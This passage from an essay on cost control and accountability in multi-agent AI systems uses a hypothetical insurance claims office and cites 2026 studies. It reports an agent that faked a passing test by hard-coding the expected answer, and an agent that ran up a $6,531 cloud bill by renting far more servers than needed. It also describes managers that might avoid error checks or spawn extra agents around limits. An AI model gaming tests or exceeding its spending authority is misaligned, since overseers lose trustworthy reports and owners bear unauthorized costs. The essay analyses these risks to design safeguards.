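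In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) tested a version of the rule with three agents that researched, analyzed and reported on 50 topics. The agents' budgets never added up to more than the total budget. In one trial, though, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the harness stopped it. The harness learns how many tokens a call used only when the call ends, so one large call can exceed the limit.

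The overshoot can be much larger on a small budget. When Bartak (2026) set a one-cent ceiling in *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?*, two runs stopped only after their estimated usage had reached about 48 and 40 cents.

Khan's solution is to reserve the most each call could cost before making the call, then refund whatever it doesn't spend. This prevented overruns in tests with live models, but the default estimation method reserved four to six times the actual cost. If a call costs 10 cents and the harness reserves 50, a $1 budget allows only two calls at a time instead of ten. More accurate estimates reduce this problem, though the most accurate method added roughly one to two seconds to each call. Reserving money this way also can't guarantee a spending limit for models that reason before answering, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the output limit doesn't cover.

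Agents that work at the same time can also overspend a shared budget. Suppose two subagents both see that 50 cents remain, and each starts a 40-cent call. Together they spend 80 cents. When Khan reproduced this error with an ordinary shared counter, the agents overspent in all 30 runs. Locking the counter while one agent used it prevented the error in all 30 runs. The lock is a simple fix, but the developer has to remember to use it. Khan also offers a version in the programming language Rust that rejects a program if it tries to spend the same budget twice.

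Lost messages can break even a correctly locked budget. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe a failure that could happen in the claims office as follows:

1. The insurer authorizes two engineers' reports at $50 each, and the manager gives two subagents permission to buy one each.
2. The second subagent buys its report.
3. The first orders one too, but the seller's reply gets lost. The manager assumes that the order failed and takes back the $50.
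4. The manager gives the $50 to the second subagent, which buys another report.
5. The first order goes through after all, so the insurer owes $150.

Zhu and Wang would keep the $50 set aside until the seller confirms whether the sale happened, and write it off if nobody can find out. Spending stayed within budget in their tests on small simulated systems with no live models, which included deliberate crashes, repeated messages and late replies. In a real office, this rule could leave money idle while the manager waits for slow sellers.

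The insurer also needs a limit outside the harness in case the harness fails. Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026) notes that OpenAI's spending alerts notify the customer but do not stop requests. A separate hard limit does stop them. A prepaid balance may not cap spending if it refills automatically. Churchill (2026), in *The token wallet that refilled itself*, describes an executive whose card was automatically charged another $1,000 whenever his agent's $1,000 balance ran out.

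### Tracing each charge to a mandate

A shared budget limits total spending but doesn't show what the money was for. If the director asks the manager to review fire claims, the harness could create an identifier for that request and attach it to every handoff, model call and invoice that follows. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a similar record, which traces authority from the human user down to each agent. The surrounding software signs the record and stores six limits with it, including ones on computing cost, irreversible actions and the depth of delegation. Agents can't negotiate these limits, which can only get tighter further down the chain.

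With such an identifier, SoluTerminal could have worked out how much of the 57% ultimately came from a person's request. Existing products record some of this information. Anthropic shows Claude Code subscribers what share of their recent usage went to subagents. Docker's agent software displays usage against each budget's limits on money, tokens and time, and can show each agent's cost. For Claude's work in shared channels, Anthropic separates spending on conversations people started from spending on scheduled work and work Claude started on its own.

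These categories can be too broad to be useful. A thread may count as started by a person because of a single mention of Claude, however much work follows. Similarly, everything an AI manager does could carry the identifier for "run the claims office". To see which decision led to a charge, the director would also need an identifier for each task and another for each handoff.

A manager could also break the chain, deliberately or not. If it schedules a job for tomorrow or messages another department's agent, the new work may start under a new identifier. The harness should copy the original identifier automatically, because a manager that enters it itself can get it wrong.

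Shared workers complicate both the accounts and the budget. If two deputies consult the same fraud specialist, the accounts can split the specialist's cost between them. But if both deputies pass on the same 50 cents, the specialist still has only 50 cents to spend. Zhu and Wang warn that adding the two amounts would create money the insurer never authorized.

### Contractors and people

A token budget, however strict, does not count what an agent buys elsewhere, such as cloud servers. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, reports that an agent rented five large cloud servers for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have handled. The bill reached $6,531 in a day, and Amazon later reduced it to $1,894.

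The claims manager could shift costs in the same way. Suppose a contractor offers to do the date checks for 8 cents a batch, with the same error rate as the subagent. The insurer's token bill would fall from 9 cents to 3 cents, but its total payments would rise from 9 cents to 11 cents. The budget therefore has to be set in money and include contractor fees.

Human checking costs enough to change the result of a cost comparison. At $36 an hour, an employee's time costs the insurer one cent a second. If a claims handler spends five seconds on each delegated batch, the full cost of the batch rises from 12 cents to 17. A manager whose budget covers only tokens and fees could reduce its own spending by sending every doubtful date to a person, even though the insurer would still pay for that person's time.

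But if the manager pays for people's time out of its own budget, it may not ask for help when it should. The insurer could include that time in the full accounts without charging it to the manager's budget. The director would still see the cost, and could review the cases the manager sends to people if it sends too many.

Having an AI check work can also cost more than it appears to. Mane (2026), in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, warns of a "verification tax" when an expensive model rereads everything a cheap one has read, and suggests giving the expensive model only the finished change and the original specification. This saves money, but the reviewer may miss a problem in the material the cheap model read, such as a doubtful invoice.

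### Who pays for errors

Counting a subagent's cost and errors against the unit that delegated the work gives that unit a reason to delegate carefully and write better task descriptions. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that careful task specifications can substantially reduce token use on some coding tasks. A vague description may cause a subagent to use more tokens, and the manager that wrote the description should bear that cost.

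An AI manager has no salary to lose, so a charge has to affect it in some other way. The harness can deduct the charge from the manager's remaining budget or include it in the manager's instructions. A developer can also make the charge part of the reward in training. A charge that appears only in a report to the director may not change what the manager does.

Because the manager pays only for errors that somebody finds, it has an incentive to avoid checks. Agents also sometimes hide failures without that incentive. Mane gave a small model a task on which the honest result was a failed test. In 10 of 13 configurations, the agent "passed" by writing the expected answer directly into the code. The insurer should therefore estimate the error rate from claims that the director samples, not from the manager's own count.

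Charging the manager for errors can also distort which claims it takes on. If every mistake costs it the same, it may keep easy claims and pass difficult ones to another department. The insurer would have to compare the manager's error rate with the normal rate for claims of the same type.

### How limits can backfire

A manager can easily get around a spending limit on each agent by starting more agents. Suppose a job needs $1.60 of work, and each agent spends another 10 cents reading background. One agent could finish it for $1.70. If the limit is 50 cents per agent, the manager needs four agents, and the job costs $2. If the insurer lowers the limit to 20 cents, each agent has only 10 cents left for work. The manager then needs 16 agents, and the job costs $3.20, nearly twice what one agent would have spent, even though every agent stays within the limit.

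Starting more agents may be the manager's only way to finish, so it need not be trying to evade anything. Zhu and Wang note a similar gap in AIP, a system for passing identity and permissions between agents. AIP puts a spending ceiling on each permission but does not keep a running balance. If a manager gave five agents a ceiling of $50 each, they could spend $250 in total unless other software added up their spending.

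Limiting the number of steps does not reliably limit spending. In Khan's tests with a budget of about half a cent, systems that counted steps exceeded the budget by as much as 1,395%, because some models wrote much longer answers than others.

A budget for the whole tree limits total use however many agents are created, but the manager still has to divide it among them. Bai and colleagues found that models are bad at predicting their own token use. The correlation between predicted and actual use was never above 0.39, and every model tended to underestimate. A manager that gives each subagent only the predicted amount will therefore often cut off useful work partway through. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10% to 15% of the budget and reclaiming whatever finished agents have not spent.

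When money is short, review is easy to cut. Suppose an insurer's system spends 9 cents a batch, including 3 cents to delegate the date checks and review the results. Review accounts for 2 of those 3 cents, and skipping it raises the expected cost of errors from 3 cents to 8. The system's bill falls to 7 cents, but the full cost, including errors, rises from 12 cents to 15. If the insurer limited the bill to 8 cents a batch, it would get the unreviewed version.

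Another experiment by Ye and Tan illustrates this trade-off. One agent wrote code, and another tested it and sent it back for revision. With a token limit and at most three rounds, the agents used 90% fewer tokens than with no token limit and up to six rounds. The average number of rounds fell from 3 to 1.7, and the share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%. With only 70 problems, the drop in success could be due to chance. If it is real, the limits saved about 440,000 tokens for each extra failure, or roughly $1 to $4 at GPT-6.1-Sol's rates. That saving is worth a failed practice problem, but not a failure that costs an insurer $30.

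Much of the saving probably came from stopping a few runaway attempts, since token use varied enormously without the limits. A looser limit might have stopped those attempts while still allowing useful checks.

The insurer could protect checking by giving it a budget that the manager can't spend on anything else. But checking is coordination work, so a bureau-shaping manager might use up that budget on checks that find nothing. The director could test for this by planting known errors in some batches and varying the checking budget. If the manager catches as many errors with half the money, the other half is paying for surplus coordination.
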